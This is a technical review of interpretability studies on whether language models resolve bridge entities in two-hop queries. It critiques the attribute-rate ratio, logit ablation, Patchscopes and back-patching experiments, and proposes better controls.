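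### Sorting queries by how the model answers them

Yang, Sun and colleagues used the attribute rate to look for the bridge entity's attributes. They wanted to distinguish shortcuts from latent reasoning, in which the model identifies the bridge entity internally and then retrieves a fact about it. They collected two-hop queries from existing datasets and kept those the model completed correctly, which left 4,728 for LLaMA 2 7B.

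They put a query in the shortcut set if it failed one of three tests:

- **Rewording.** They replaced words with synonyms. If the answer changed, the model had probably memorised the original wording (132 queries).
- **Hiding the source.** If the model still answered correctly, the wording of the question was enough (728 queries).
- **Hiding a relation.** If the model still answered correctly, the source's name was enough (1,018 queries).

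This gave 1,878 shortcut queries. To enter the latent-reasoning set, a query had to pass all three tests and have a single correct answer. The model also had to answer each hop correctly on its own and mention the expected bridge entity when prompted to write out its reasoning (chain-of-thought). 328 queries met these conditions. The other 2,522, more than half of the total, belong to neither set.

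### Attribute rates for the source, bridge and answer

Yang and colleagues built a bag of words from Wikipedia for each of the three entities in a query. They applied the logit lens to the state at the last token of the source's name and took the top 1,000 tokens, whereas Geva and colleagues had used 50. The same list gives three attribute rates: AR(source), AR(bridge) and AR(answer).

In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge rate was 58 percent for latent reasoning and 5 percent for shortcuts. The answer rate (38 and 35 percent) and the source rate (53 and 48 percent) differed little between the two cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes information about the bridge entity at the source's name when it reasons, but not when it uses a shortcut.

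In the latent-reasoning queries, the bridge entity's name ranked highest in the middle layers, where it was near the top of the vocabulary on average. The answer's average rank settled at around 980. In the upper layers, the bridge entity's rank and probability dropped sharply, but its attribute rate declined only slightly. In one printed example, "The capital of the country with the Pyramids of Giza is", "Egypt" is the second token listed for layer 5 and the first for layer 15, but is not listed for layer 25.

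Two interventions help explain where this information comes from and where it goes. When Yang and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the source, the answer's probability fell by 40 to 50 percent at the most affected layers in both sets of queries, so the model depends on the source's state in both. When they zeroed sublayers, the early MLPs had a large effect on the attribute rates, while attention mattered more in the middle layers. Attention may be bringing in the words of the description, such as "the country with", but it could equally be bringing in the earlier tokens of the name.

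### The Attribute Rate Ratio

Since the answer rate is similar in both sets, Yang and colleagues used it as a reference for the bridge rate. They call the result the Attribute Rate Ratio:

$$\mathrm{ARR} = \log \frac{\mathrm{AR}(\text{bridge})}{\mathrm{AR}(\text{answer})}$$

They calculate it over a few consecutive layers around the point where the bridge rate levels off, five for LLaMA 2 7B and seven for the 13B model. A value above zero means that more of the top 1,000 tokens belong to the bridge entity's set than to the answer's, and it counts as latent reasoning. A value of zero or below counts as a shortcut.

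With the average rates for LLaMA 2 7B, the ratio is log(58/38) ≈ 0.42 for latent reasoning and log(5/35) ≈ −1.95 for shortcuts.

To validate the metric, Yang and colleagues changed the queries and the models in two ways. They replaced the source with another, for example the Eiffel Tower with Big Ben, which also changes the bridge entity. Separately, they fine-tuned the models on texts that state the answer right after the question, to encourage a direct link between source and answer. The table shows the average rates in percent, with the ratio calculated from them using natural logarithms:

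| Model and queries | Source | Bridge | Answer | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B, latent reasoning** | 53 | 58 | 38 | 0.42 |
| source replaced | 28 | 15 | 25 | −0.51 |
| fine-tuned towards shortcuts | 57 | 27 | 37 | −0.32 |
| **7B, shortcuts** | 48 | 5 | 35 | −1.95 |
| source replaced | 15 | 4 | 9 | −0.81 |
| fine-tuned towards shortcuts | 46 | 5 | 38 | −2.03 |
| **13B, latent reasoning** | 54 | 61 | 40 | 0.42 |
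| source replaced | 35 | 18 | 16 | 0.12 |
| fine-tuned towards shortcuts | 52 | 24 | 36 | −0.41 |
| **13B, shortcuts** | 52 | 8 | 38 | −1.56 |
| source replaced | 29 | 6 | 17 | −1.04 |
| fine-tuned towards shortcuts | 48 | 7 | 37 | −1.67 |

The fine-tuning result is more informative. After fine-tuning, the bridge rate fell from 58 to 27 percent, while the answer rate hardly changed. The prompts and entities stayed the same, so the sizes of the attribute sets can't explain the drop. Fine-tuning changed something about how the model processes the source, but the bridge rate was still far above the 5 percent for shortcuts.

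Replacing the source would lower the bridge rate under almost any explanation, because the state at "Big Ben" is unlikely to carry France's attributes. In the 13B model, the ratio stayed above zero, so on average the metric would still classify these queries as latent reasoning about the original bridge entity. Yang and colleagues describe both tests as indirect and list the lack of rigorous verification as a limitation.

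The replacement also provides a baseline for how often a state matches the attribute sets of unrelated entities. All three rates fell, so the researchers must have scored the new state against the original entities' sets. In the 7B model, the answer rate exceeded this baseline by 13 points for latent reasoning (38 against 25) and by 26 points for shortcuts (35 against 9). Because the two answer rates are similar before subtracting the baseline but not after, they are a doubtful reference for the bridge rate. In the 13B model, the excess was similar in the two groups, at 24 and 21 points.

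### How accurately it sorts the queries

Yang and colleagues tested the threshold on eight models. The table gives the number of queries in each set and the percentage that the ratio classified correctly:

| Model | Shortcut queries | Correct | Latent-reasoning queries | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1,878 | 90.31 | 328 | 87.78 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 2,246 | 91.23 | 543 | 88.33 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 574 | 89.39 | 87 | 85.79 |
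| Pythia 12B | 686 | 90.01 | 102 | 86.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.3B | 1,104 | 90.21 | 213 | 86.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 1,725 | 91.11 | 357 | 87.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 1,758 | 91.45 | 462 | 88.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 1,930 | 92.10 | 523 | 89.02 |

The two sets are very uneven, so for LLaMA 2 7B, labeling every query a shortcut would be right 85 percent of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for each set avoids this problem but does not show how often a query labeled as latent reasoning is a shortcut. The ratio would correctly label about 288 of the 328 latent-reasoning queries and mislabel about 182 of the 1,878 shortcuts, so only about 61 percent of the queries it labeled as latent reasoning would come from the latent-reasoning set.

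These are also the clearest cases. Yang and colleagues didn't test the metric on the 2,522 queries in neither set, which would probably be harder to classify. They also don't report choosing the layers on separate data. The ratio may not be needed either, since the average bridge rates of 58 and 5 percent are so far apart that the bridge rate alone might work as well.

Some of the published figures don't add up:

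- Of Pythia 6.9B's 87 latent-reasoning queries, 74 correct would be 85.06 percent and 75 would be 86.21 percent, so 85.79 percent isn't possible for a single pass. None of the eight accuracies for latent reasoning matches a whole number of queries. They may be averages over several runs or layers, but the paper doesn't describe any.
- After fine-tuning, the paper marks a change in the answer rate from 35 to 38 percent as a rise of one point.
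- For one group of queries in a later experiment, the shares above and below zero are 72 and 38 percent, which add up to 110.
- In a worked example with three hops, the values labelled as the ratio are differences between two scores, without a logarithm.
- In the examples that accompany the validation, the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.42 and from 0.65 to 0.20. Both final values are positive, so the metric would still classify the queries as latent reasoning.

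Most of these could be slips that don't affect the main contrast, but they are a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

### Lowering the scores of bridge-related tokens

A high bridge rate doesn't show that the model uses the bridge entity's attributes. Yang and colleagues tested this with logit ablation, which edits the scores that the logit lens reads from a state and converts them back into a state:

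$$h' = W_U^{+}\,(W_U h + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the scores and $W_U^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, which gives the state whose scores come closest to the edited ones. The researchers lowered the scores of tokens in the bridge entity's set but not the source's, and spread the amount removed over other tokens, mostly ones found only in the source's set. They made this edit over seven consecutive layers in LLaMA 2 7B and ten in the 13B model.

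The answer's probability fell substantially, though by less in the larger model. Yang and colleagues conclude that information about the bridge entity is decisive for the answer.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the edited tokens can include the answer. For the question about the language of the country where Machu Picchu is located, the bridge entity is Peru and the answer is "Spanish", which is almost certainly in Peru's set. Unless "Spanish" is also in Machu Picchu's set, the edit lowers the answer's own score. Yang and colleagues write that changing the weight of answer-related tokens made no significant difference, but they give no figures.

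The edit is also imprecise. A state in LLaMA 2 7B has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so most edits to the scores don't correspond to any possible state. If $\delta$ pointed in a random direction, only about an eighth of its squared length would remain after the conversion, and the scores of unrelated tokens would also change. Lowering the scores of an equal number of unrelated tokens would show how much damage the procedure does by itself. A comparison with the shortcut queries would also help, because the edit should matter much less there. The reported results cover only the latent-reasoning set.

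### Adding a false fact to the prompt

If a model answers through the bridge entity, a false statement about the first hop should mislead it more easily. Yang and colleagues added such statements to questions that the models had answered correctly. For example, they stated that the footballer Callum McManaman was born in France, then asked in which borough he was born.

In LLaMA 2 7B, the ratio was positive for 23 percent of the questions on which the model kept its correct answer and 46 percent of those on which it changed to a wrong one. For the 32B DeepSeek model, the shares were 15 and 59 percent. Both differences are in the expected direction, and this evidence comes from a behaviour that was not used to sort the original queries. But the ratio was below zero for over half of the questions on which LLaMA 2 7B changed to a wrong answer, so it would be a poor predictor for a single question.

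The researchers also gave the models correct first-hop facts for questions the models had got wrong. Of the questions LLaMA 2 7B then answered correctly, 74 percent had a positive ratio, compared with 48 percent of those it still got wrong. The added fact names the bridge entity, so if the researchers calculated the ratio with that fact in the prompt, its text could have raised the bridge rate directly.

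### Other explanations for the contrast

The most serious problem is that the model can answer the first hop of every latent-reasoning query, but shortcut queries didn't have to meet this requirement. One query is about the citizenship of the director of the film *Lilli's Marriage*. If a model has never learned that the director was Jaap Speyer, it can't encode his attributes at the title, and a low bridge rate would reflect this missing fact rather than show that the model had bypassed a bridge entity it could identify.

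The chain-of-thought filter widens this difference because it selects queries where the model readily gets from the source to the bridge entity when it writes out its reasoning. Ordinary enrichment of these sources should include the bridge entity. A fairer comparison would keep only shortcut queries that pass the same knowledge and chain-of-thought tests.

The labels are also uncertain. A model that can answer with the source hidden has a shortcut available, but it may not rely on that shortcut when it has the full question. The tests can also miss shortcuts because they don't involve checking the training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues looked up the queries of an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, in one large training corpus and found that the source and the answer appeared together at least once for 85 percent of them.

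Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a related pattern in models they fine-tuned on single facts. When a model began to answer a two-hop question correctly, the answer also became more probable after a prompt that left out the first relation, such as one asking which city a novel "was born" in. A model could therefore seem to combine two facts when it has strengthened a direct link between the source and the answer.

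Overlap between the attribute sets adds to the uncertainty. On average, 530 of the top 1,000 tokens for latent reasoning were in the source's set and 580 were in the bridge entity's, so at least 110 were in both. The overlap could be several times larger, and any shared token could come from enriching the source alone.

The bridge and answer entities may also be hard to tell apart in the hidden state, since Liu and colleagues could often decode both at the end of the source's name.

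None of the tests swaps the first relation for a different one. If the hidden state at "Machu Picchu" contained Peru's attributes in every context, the bridge rate would be just as high in a question about the site's altitude. The bridge rate can therefore show that the source's state contains a lot of information about the bridge entity, but not that the description caused this.

### Why is the bridge rate for shortcuts so low?

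Across the shortcut queries, an average of 350 of the top 1,000 tokens were in the answer's set and only 50, or 5 percent, were in the bridge entity's. A rate that low is hard to reconcile with overlapping sets. The paper's example of a shortcut is the question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The tokens printed for the tower include "Seine" and "Lyon", which must also be common in paragraphs about France, the bridge entity.

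Random tokens would score about as well. Yang and colleagues don't report the sizes of their sets, but if they are as large as those of Fierro and colleagues, tokens drawn uniformly from LLaMA's vocabulary would score about 6 percent.

Very small token sets are one possible explanation. With $k = 1{,}000$, a set of 50 tokens can't score above 5 percent. Obscure bridge entities like Jaap Speyer have few paragraphs on Wikipedia, and the latent-reasoning set should contain fewer of these entities because the model had to know each first hop. Entity type explains little, since the shortcut and latent-reasoning sets have a similar mix. Countries make up 24.5 percent of bridge entities in the shortcut set and 29.3 percent in the latent-reasoning set, while people make up 24.9 and 20.7 percent.

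The results with a replaced source fit this explanation. When the source was unrelated to the bridge entity, 15 percent of the top tokens still matched the bridge entity's set for latent reasoning, compared with 4 percent for shortcuts. This suggests that the sets for latent reasoning were larger or contained more common words. But that doesn't fully explain the gap, because with the original source the rate was almost four times this baseline for latent reasoning (58 against 15 percent) and only slightly above it for shortcuts (5 against 4 percent). The states for shortcut queries therefore seem to carry little about the bridge entity, either because the model skipped it or because the model had not learned the first hop.

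The high rates are puzzling too. Yang and colleagues removed word fragments from the attribute sets, but many of the printed tokens are fragments, including nine of the 17 shown for Machu Picchu, such as "cuador" and "odge". If the whole list of 1,000 had the same share of fragments, the rate couldn't exceed about 47 percent, even if every complete word matched. The filter that Sharma and colleagues applied before taking the top $k$ would leave eight of the nine fragments, because it removes only stopwords and tokens of fewer than three characters. Yang and colleagues may have used a stricter filter on the ranking without describing it.

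### Extraction prompts at a description

Attribute-extraction prompts would avoid most of the problems with overlapping bags of words, but nobody seems to have run a set of them at a descriptive mention. Researchers who use Patchscopes to look for an unnamed bridge entity generally check for its name, as Kim and colleagues still did in 2026.

An experiment in Patchscopes, meant to correct failed two-hop answers, comes close to testing whether a hidden state encodes a described entity's attributes. The state at the end of a description such as "the company that created Visual Basic Script" was inserted at the end of "The current CEO of", which is in effect an extraction prompt for one attribute. Vicuna 13B then answered 50 percent of 46 queries correctly, compared with about 20 percent when it received the whole question as text. However, a query counted as correct if any combination of source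 and target layers succeeded, which gave the model 1,600 attempts per query. The experiment also had no control for what the name "Visual Basic" would have contributed without the rest of the description.

Other experiments have moved an unnamed bridge entity between prompts. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma 2 27B completed lists that pair cities with a fact about their country. The researchers took representations from a list of calling codes that ended with the Canadian city Oshawa and patched them into a list of capitals. They regard the results as evidence that the model first infers the country.

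Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on small models trained on artificial facts. They inserted the state formed after a source and its first relation into a prompt for the second fact, in place of the bridge entity's token. For bridge entities that had never appeared in two-hop training examples, the model completely failed to produce the answer. Training it to repeat each bridge entity's token made two-hop answers possible. A state can therefore lead a model to write an entity's name without being able to replace that name in a new prompt.

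A full experiment on "the performer of Imagine" could go like this:

1. List facts about Lennon that the model can complete from his name, leaving out those connected with the song or Yoko Ono. His birthplace, birth year and elder son would be reasonable choices.
2. Run the model on "the performer of Imagine" alone, so that no second relation affects the state.
3. Insert the state at "Imagine" into prompts such as "The birthplace of x", at a target layer chosen on other entities.
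4. Repeat the procedure with the control texts in the table below.

| Source text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| John Lennon | how well the prompts work when the text names him |
| the record label of Imagine | what the song's title contributes without "performer" |
| the performer of Space Oddity | whether the answers change to those for David Bowie |

Bowie is a better control than a country or a football team because he was also a British musician of the period. *Before the Word* (2026) applies a similar standard to descriptions of everyday objects. It tests whether the resulting state is more closely related to the object's name than spelling and subject area would predict.

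If $E$ is the share of Lennon's facts that the prompts extract, the contribution of the description is

$$R = \frac{E(\text{performer of Imagine}) - E(\text{record label of Imagine})}{E(\text{John Lennon}) - E(\text{record label of Imagine})}$$

Suppose the shares, averaged over many such entities, were 45 percent for the description, 20 percent for the other relation and 70 percent for the name. $R$ would be 25/50, so the description would raise the share half as much as the name would.

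Using a second description of Lennon would test whether the result depends on one song. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a similar test in a small model trained on artificial facts, replacing the bridge entity's state with one formed from a different fact about the same entity. Early in training, the model usually failed to give the correct answer after the replacement. As it learned to answer new two-hop queries, it increasingly answered correctly despite the replacement.

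The decoder could still infer who performed Imagine from surviving words, so the strictest version would use a first hop that the decoder hasn't learned. Researchers could train a copy of the model on the fact that Lennon performed an invented song, then insert the copy's hidden states into the original model, which has learned Lennon's birthplace but has never encountered the song. If the original model produced "Liverpool" more often than with a control state, the information identifying Lennon must have come from the copy.

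A failure would be harder to interpret, because Shi found that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the state at the description no closer to the new bridge entity than before. Shi's training method would be a useful positive control because it makes the state at the description resemble the state at the entity's name. If the extraction prompts failed on a model trained this way too, the prompts would probably be at fault.

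## What enrichment at a description shows about the first hop

Suppose that researchers can decode "Liverpool" and "1940", John Lennon's birthplace and birth year, from the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine". To conclude that the model identified Lennon and used him to answer "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they need four premises:

1. The attributes belong to Lennon and not to the song.
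2. They come from the hidden state and not from the decoding method.
3. The model encoded them because of the word "performer".
4. The model uses the encoded information to find Lennon's spouse.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that the model resolved the first hop, but not that it used the result. Doubts about the premises also compound. If each premise were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, there would be about a 51 percent chance that the first three all hold and a 41 percent chance that all four do.

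### Whose attributes they are and where they come from

Yang and colleagues found different bridge rates for latent reasoning and shortcuts, which is the best evidence that the state at a description can carry the bridge entity's attributes. Testing only attributes that the song lacks, such as "Liverpool", largely answers the objection that the song and the bridge entity share attributes.

However, a model could encode "Lennon" as a fact about the song in an early layer, and later layers could then add facts about Lennon, as they would if the prompt named him. "Liverpool" would be Lennon's attribute, but it would also be decodable at the end of "the record label of Imagine", which doesn't refer to him.

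The logit lens gives the best evidence that attributes come from the state, because with an extraction prompt the decoder could work out for itself who performed Imagine. Biran and colleagues see decoding with a second prompt as an advantage, because if a model can extract Lennon from the state there, it can probably do so while answering the original query. But the second prompt can send the state through the early layers again, while in the original run only the later layers remain.

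The logit lens and Patchscopes can give very different results. Shi tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which the model could answer. The logit lens ranked the author among its top 10 tokens for 78 percent of the works at the end of "X was written by", where X is the title. It did so for at most 0.1 percent at the end of the title in "The person who wrote X died in", at every layer from 8 to 26. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes at the same position and decoded the bridge entity's name in 41 to 78 percent of queries. The models and questions differ, but such a large gap suggests that the lens misses most described entities, that much of the identification happens during decoding, or both.

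### Whether the relation makes a difference

The best evidence that the relation matters is that replacing it usually lowered the score for the bridge entity's name in LLaMA-2 models, but nobody seems to have run the same test on attributes. Biran and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't account for the role of the relations.

The main objection is that ordinary enrichment already covers many relations at once. *Back Attention* shows where a relation starts to matter. It traces which layers and positions in LLaMA 2 7B raise the score of the answer, using 889 single-fact prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", and divides the process into four stages:

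1. **Entity enrichment.** MLPs at "Mozart's" add features of Mozart.
2. **Attribute extraction at the entity.** Attention at the same position brings out his attributes, including both his mother, Maria, and his father, Leopold.
3. **Relation enrichment.** MLPs at "mother" and at the last token of the prompt combine these attributes with the relation.
4. **Attribute extraction at the relation.** Attention and MLPs at these later positions raise the score of "Maria" above that of "Leopold".

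The two stages at the entity occur mostly in layers 7 to 20, and the two at the relation in layers 20 to 31. With this word order, showing that the model has resolved "Mozart's mother" would require examining the state at "mother".

In "the performer of Imagine", the relation comes first, so all four stages could take place at "Imagine". A test there therefore needs to replace the relation.

### Whether the model uses the bridge entity

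Shi's interventions give strong evidence that a model can use an entity at the end of a description. Shi took the hidden state at an entity's name in a neutral sentence and inserted it at the last token of the description in a two-hop query. In three models that had received no new facts, accuracy on 213 queries rose from 43–51 percent to 57–68 percent. In fine-tuned models that had just learned a new first-hop fact, inserting the new entity also raised accuracy. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent accuracy.

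On a separate set of queries, the insertion worked best in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and had little effect in late layers. When Shi stopped later tokens from attending to the description from layer 24 on, the model kept 99 percent of its correct answers, so attributes that first become decodable in those layers probably arrive too late to affect the answer.

Inserting a hidden state at this position doesn't show what the model normally encodes there. When Shi blocked attention to the position from the early layers on, the three models lost only 40 to 48 percent of their correct answers. They may have reached the remaining correct answers through a shortcut or information from other tokens. Zahedi and colleagues swapped U.S. states at a city's token, which usually changed the answer to match. These swaps are closer to normal processing because they replaced a bridge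 entity that was already decodable at that token.

Several other results show that a decodable bridge entity can be useless to the model. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes experiments that rewarded models during training for making the bridge entity decodable. One version of the reward used the logit lens and the other used the entity's input embedding, but neither improved two-hop accuracy. This is only moderate evidence, because the first version trained unstably and the second tended to overfit, so the entity may not have been decodable on new questions.

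*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* is a cleaner example. The researchers trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 artificial facts and on two-hop queries built from 95 percent of them. The model learned to answer new combinations of those facts. It failed when the second hop used one of the other 5 percent, even though it had learned that fact and its lower layers had formed the bridge entity correctly. For these facts, the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output, not to look up a fact about an entity.

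The bridge entity was also in a form that didn't match the model's normal input. Its state in the two-hop query had a cosine similarity of about zero with the early-layer state at the entity's own token. Making the upper four layers share parameters with the lower four raised the similarity to 0.81. It also raised accuracy to 97 percent on queries where only the second fact came from the 5 percent, and to 84 percent where both did.

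Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, also used artificial facts. When they trained their model to predict every token, not just the answer, its accuracy on two-hop questions with unfamiliar bridge entities rose and then fell. The decline occurred in the second hop, even though the model still recalled both facts.

Whether a model uses encoded information can also depend on the question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters in a row. Each character's trait could still be decoded at the next character's description. The model used such information to answer who came after a given character, but not to answer whether anyone was tall.

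### Back-patching and late resolution

Biran and colleagues suggest that models often fail on two-hop queries because they resolve the first hop too late. By the time the last token has information about Lennon, only the upper layers may be left to find his spouse, and these layers may not hold that fact. To test this idea, the researchers introduced back-patching:

1. Run the query and save the state at one position after layer $\ell_s$, for example layer 20.
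2. Run the same query again and put the saved state at the same position after an earlier layer $\ell_t$, for example layer 5.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and generate an answer.

In this example, layers 6 to 20 process the state twice, so a 32-layer model in effect has 47 layers at that position. No information from outside the query enters the model.

The researchers back-patched either "Imagine" or the last token of the query. They counted a failed query as fixed if at least one pair of layers led to the right answer.

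The table also lists two average layers. "Name" is the layer where the bridge entity's name first became decodable at "Imagine", and "transfer" is the layer where critical information first moved from "Imagine" to the last token.

| Model | Correct queries: name / transfer | Failed queries: name / transfer | Fixed at "Imagine" | Fixed at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 / 12.8 | 9.1 / 8.1 | 41% | 42% |
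| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 / 15.5 | 7.4 / 17.0 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 / 10.2 | 11.9 / 7.5 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 / 29.1 | 29.2 / 20.1 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.9 / 8.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 / 11.2 | 6.3 / 9.3 | 63% | 62% |

The timing supports late resolution in LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models. In their correct queries, the name appeared before the transfer, while in their failed queries the transfer came first. But the test for failed queries was looser, which would tend to make it detect a transfer earlier. Blocking attention counted as interrupting critical information if it changed the generated text at all, whereas for correct queries it had to make the answer wrong.

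Back-patching also fixed the largest share of failures in the two Pythia models, even though the first hop doesn't seem to have come too late in them. In their failed queries, the name appeared about three layers before the transfer. The paper's headline result, 66 percent of failures fixed, comes from these models.

The search over layer pairs inflates these percentages, as the search over target layers does for extraction prompts. A model with $L$ layers has $L(L-1)/2$ pairs in which the source layer is later than the target, which is 496 for a 32-layer model and 3,160 for LLaMA 3 70B. If each pair had an independent 0.1 percent chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for 39 percent of queries in the smaller model and 96 percent in the larger one. The real inflation is smaller because the pairs aren't independent. The 66 percent figure is the share of failures that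 at least one layer pair could fix, and no single pair would fix that many.

The same rule explains why back-patching preserved 100 percent of the correct answers. An answer counted as preserved if at least one pair left it intact, so the result doesn't show that back-patching is usually harmless.

The successful layer pairs in LLaMA 2 13B followed a pattern. Back-patching "Imagine" worked best with states from lower layers, while back-patching the last token worked best with states from upper layers inserted into lower ones. This is some evidence that the extra processing helps with each hop. Choosing the layer pair on separate queries would give a fairer success rate, and inserting a random change of similar size would show how often any disturbance produces the right answer.

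In the LLaMA models, back-patching the last token fixed at least as many queries as back-patching "Imagine". This suggests that queries often failed at the second hop. Even when a model had already identified Lennon, more layers could still help it find his spouse.

*Back Attention* describes a related failure in LLaMA 2 7B. Of 568 two-hop queries about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the correct answer scored highest in 52.3 percent, the bridge entity (here Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4 percent, and the answer to "Mozart's spouse" in 5.3 percent. The state at "mother" influenced the output more when the bridge entity scored highest than when the correct answer did. The last token drew on that state at around layer 28 of 32, which raised the score of the correct answer, Leopold, but raised Maria's even more.

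This partly supports the idea of late resolution, because few layers remained to look up Maria's spouse. It also shows that the model can answer wrongly even when there is strong evidence at the description that it resolved the first hop.

The researchers then trained a small extra component that gives layer 6 access to states from later layers. On the dataset from Biran and colleagues, accuracy in four models rose from 7–12 percent to 37–48 percent. Using the component avoids a separate search for each query, but some of the gain may come from training on the task.

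### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model answers one hop at a time, the bridge entity should be decodable before the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four hops. They included only questions where the model answered the whole question and each individual hop correctly. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity's name was decodable, both at the end of the source's name and at the last token of the question.

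The table shows the averages for Llama 3 8B. The last column covers only questions where both entities were decodable.

| Hops | First bridge entity, at the source | Answer, at the last token | Questions where the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 | 37% of 258 |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 | 46% of 185 |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 | 70% of 116 |

Liu and colleagues call the reversed order layer-order inversion. It doesn't occur on average for two-hop questions, but the answer was decodable first in more than a third of individual two-hop questions.

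The average inversion for four-hop questions is small. The answer came 1.4 layers before the first bridge entity in the raw results, and 0.2 or 0.8 layers before it with only the texts most similar to the question. In GPT-J, the answer came about four layers after the first bridge entity. Accidental mentions of common answers, such as countries, could also account for some of the inversion.

To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues propose a probabilistic version of the account in which early MLPs recall facts and later attention extracts one of them. In their version, shallow layers recall many related entities, including some from later hops. This recall happens across layers at one token and also across tokens, as the growing context makes some entities more likely. Deeper attention layers then select the answer. They write the probability of the answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a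 sum over possible paths $\pi$:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

One path goes through each bridge entity in turn, and another goes directly from the context to the answer. A model can combine both in a single response. The formula makes this idea precise, but the researchers don't measure how much each path contributes to an answer.

To test whether early information at the last few tokens affects the answer, they replaced the states there with states from a run in which they had added noise to the source's name. In GPT-J, this lowered the answer's probability more than replacing states at the source did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, it had much less effect than replacing states at the source. The early answers in Llama 3 may therefore contribute little to its output, even though they produce the clearest inversion.

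Under this account, back-patching could also succeed because a state from a later layer strengthens the model's early recall of the answer. A successful back-patch therefore doesn't have to mean that the bridge entity came too late.

Decoding Lennon from "the performer of Imagine" doesn't show that he was a necessary step, since the model may have reached Yoko Ono partly through him and partly through the song.

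### Bridge entities at the last token

Enrichment may also be absent at the description because the model resolves the first hop elsewhere. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial facts and questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" They trained linear probes to decode each intermediate entity at every token from the end of the name onward.

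In a model that had learned to answer four-hop questions, only the last token before the answer consistently encoded all the intermediate entities. Patching the earlier tokens had no effect on the answer. At the last token, replacing the first entity in the chain mattered most in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later entities in deeper layers. The model therefore resolved the hops in order, but only at the end of the prompt. All the relations came before "Jennifer", so the state there could have drawn on them, but the model didn't use it to resolve the hops.

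It isn't clear how often large pretrained models do the same. These models were small, and every question ended with the same "Answer:" prompt, so they could reliably do the computation there. Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge entity at the last token in 34 to 75 percent of correct queries, but that information may have come from the description.

Yao and colleagues also proved that, if the attention pattern doesn't depend on the source entity, some sets of relations require depth to grow with the number of hops $k$:

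$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the size of the hidden state and $H$ the number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem supports the general idea that a model can run out of layers, but it doesn't explain failures on two-hop queries.

### Combining names and attributes

Testing for both the bridge entity's name and attributes that only the bridge entity has gives four possible results.

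| Name decodable | Bridge-only attributes decodable | Most likely explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the model identified Lennon | fairly strong if the result depends on "performer" |
| yes | no | "Lennon" is a fact about the song, or a word the model is about to output | moderate if the same attributes are decodable from his name |
| no | yes | the model identified Lennon in a form that the name test misses | moderate if the attributes rule out similar people |
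| no | no | several explanations remain | weak |

When both are decodable, first-hop resolution is the simplest explanation if the result depends on "performer" and a control rules out the decoder as the source. To test whether the model uses Lennon to reach its answer, one could replace the state with the state from a different description of him, such as "the author of In His Own Write". If the answer remains Yoko Ono, but changes when the inserted state comes from a description of David Bowie, the model is probably using the person described.

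**Only the name is decodable.** The fine-tuned models that Shi studied show a related problem. After one learned that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya was a citizen of Latvia, it gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country. Shi didn't test for attributes, so this example only suggests what decoding a name without its attributes might mean. Missing attributes could also reflect poor extraction prompts.

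**Only the attributes are decodable.** This result shouldn't be surprising, since Hochman and colleagues found that a model often has an attribute available when the entity's name isn't decodable. "Liverpool" alone would be weak evidence of a resolved first hop, because it also fits Paul McCartney. "1940" and "Julian" together would be much stronger evidence, and better than the name alone.

**Neither is decodable.** The model may have failed to identify Lennon, identified him at the last token, or used a shortcut. The decoding method may also have missed him. In Shi's test of authors, the logit lens almost never showed the author at the description, but the model still answered 27 percent of 758 two-hop questions correctly. Inserting the state for the author's name raised accuracy to 39 percent, so a better representation at the description would have helped with some questions. One could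 narrow down the explanations by looking for Lennon at the last token and swapping the states at each position to see which swap changes the answer.
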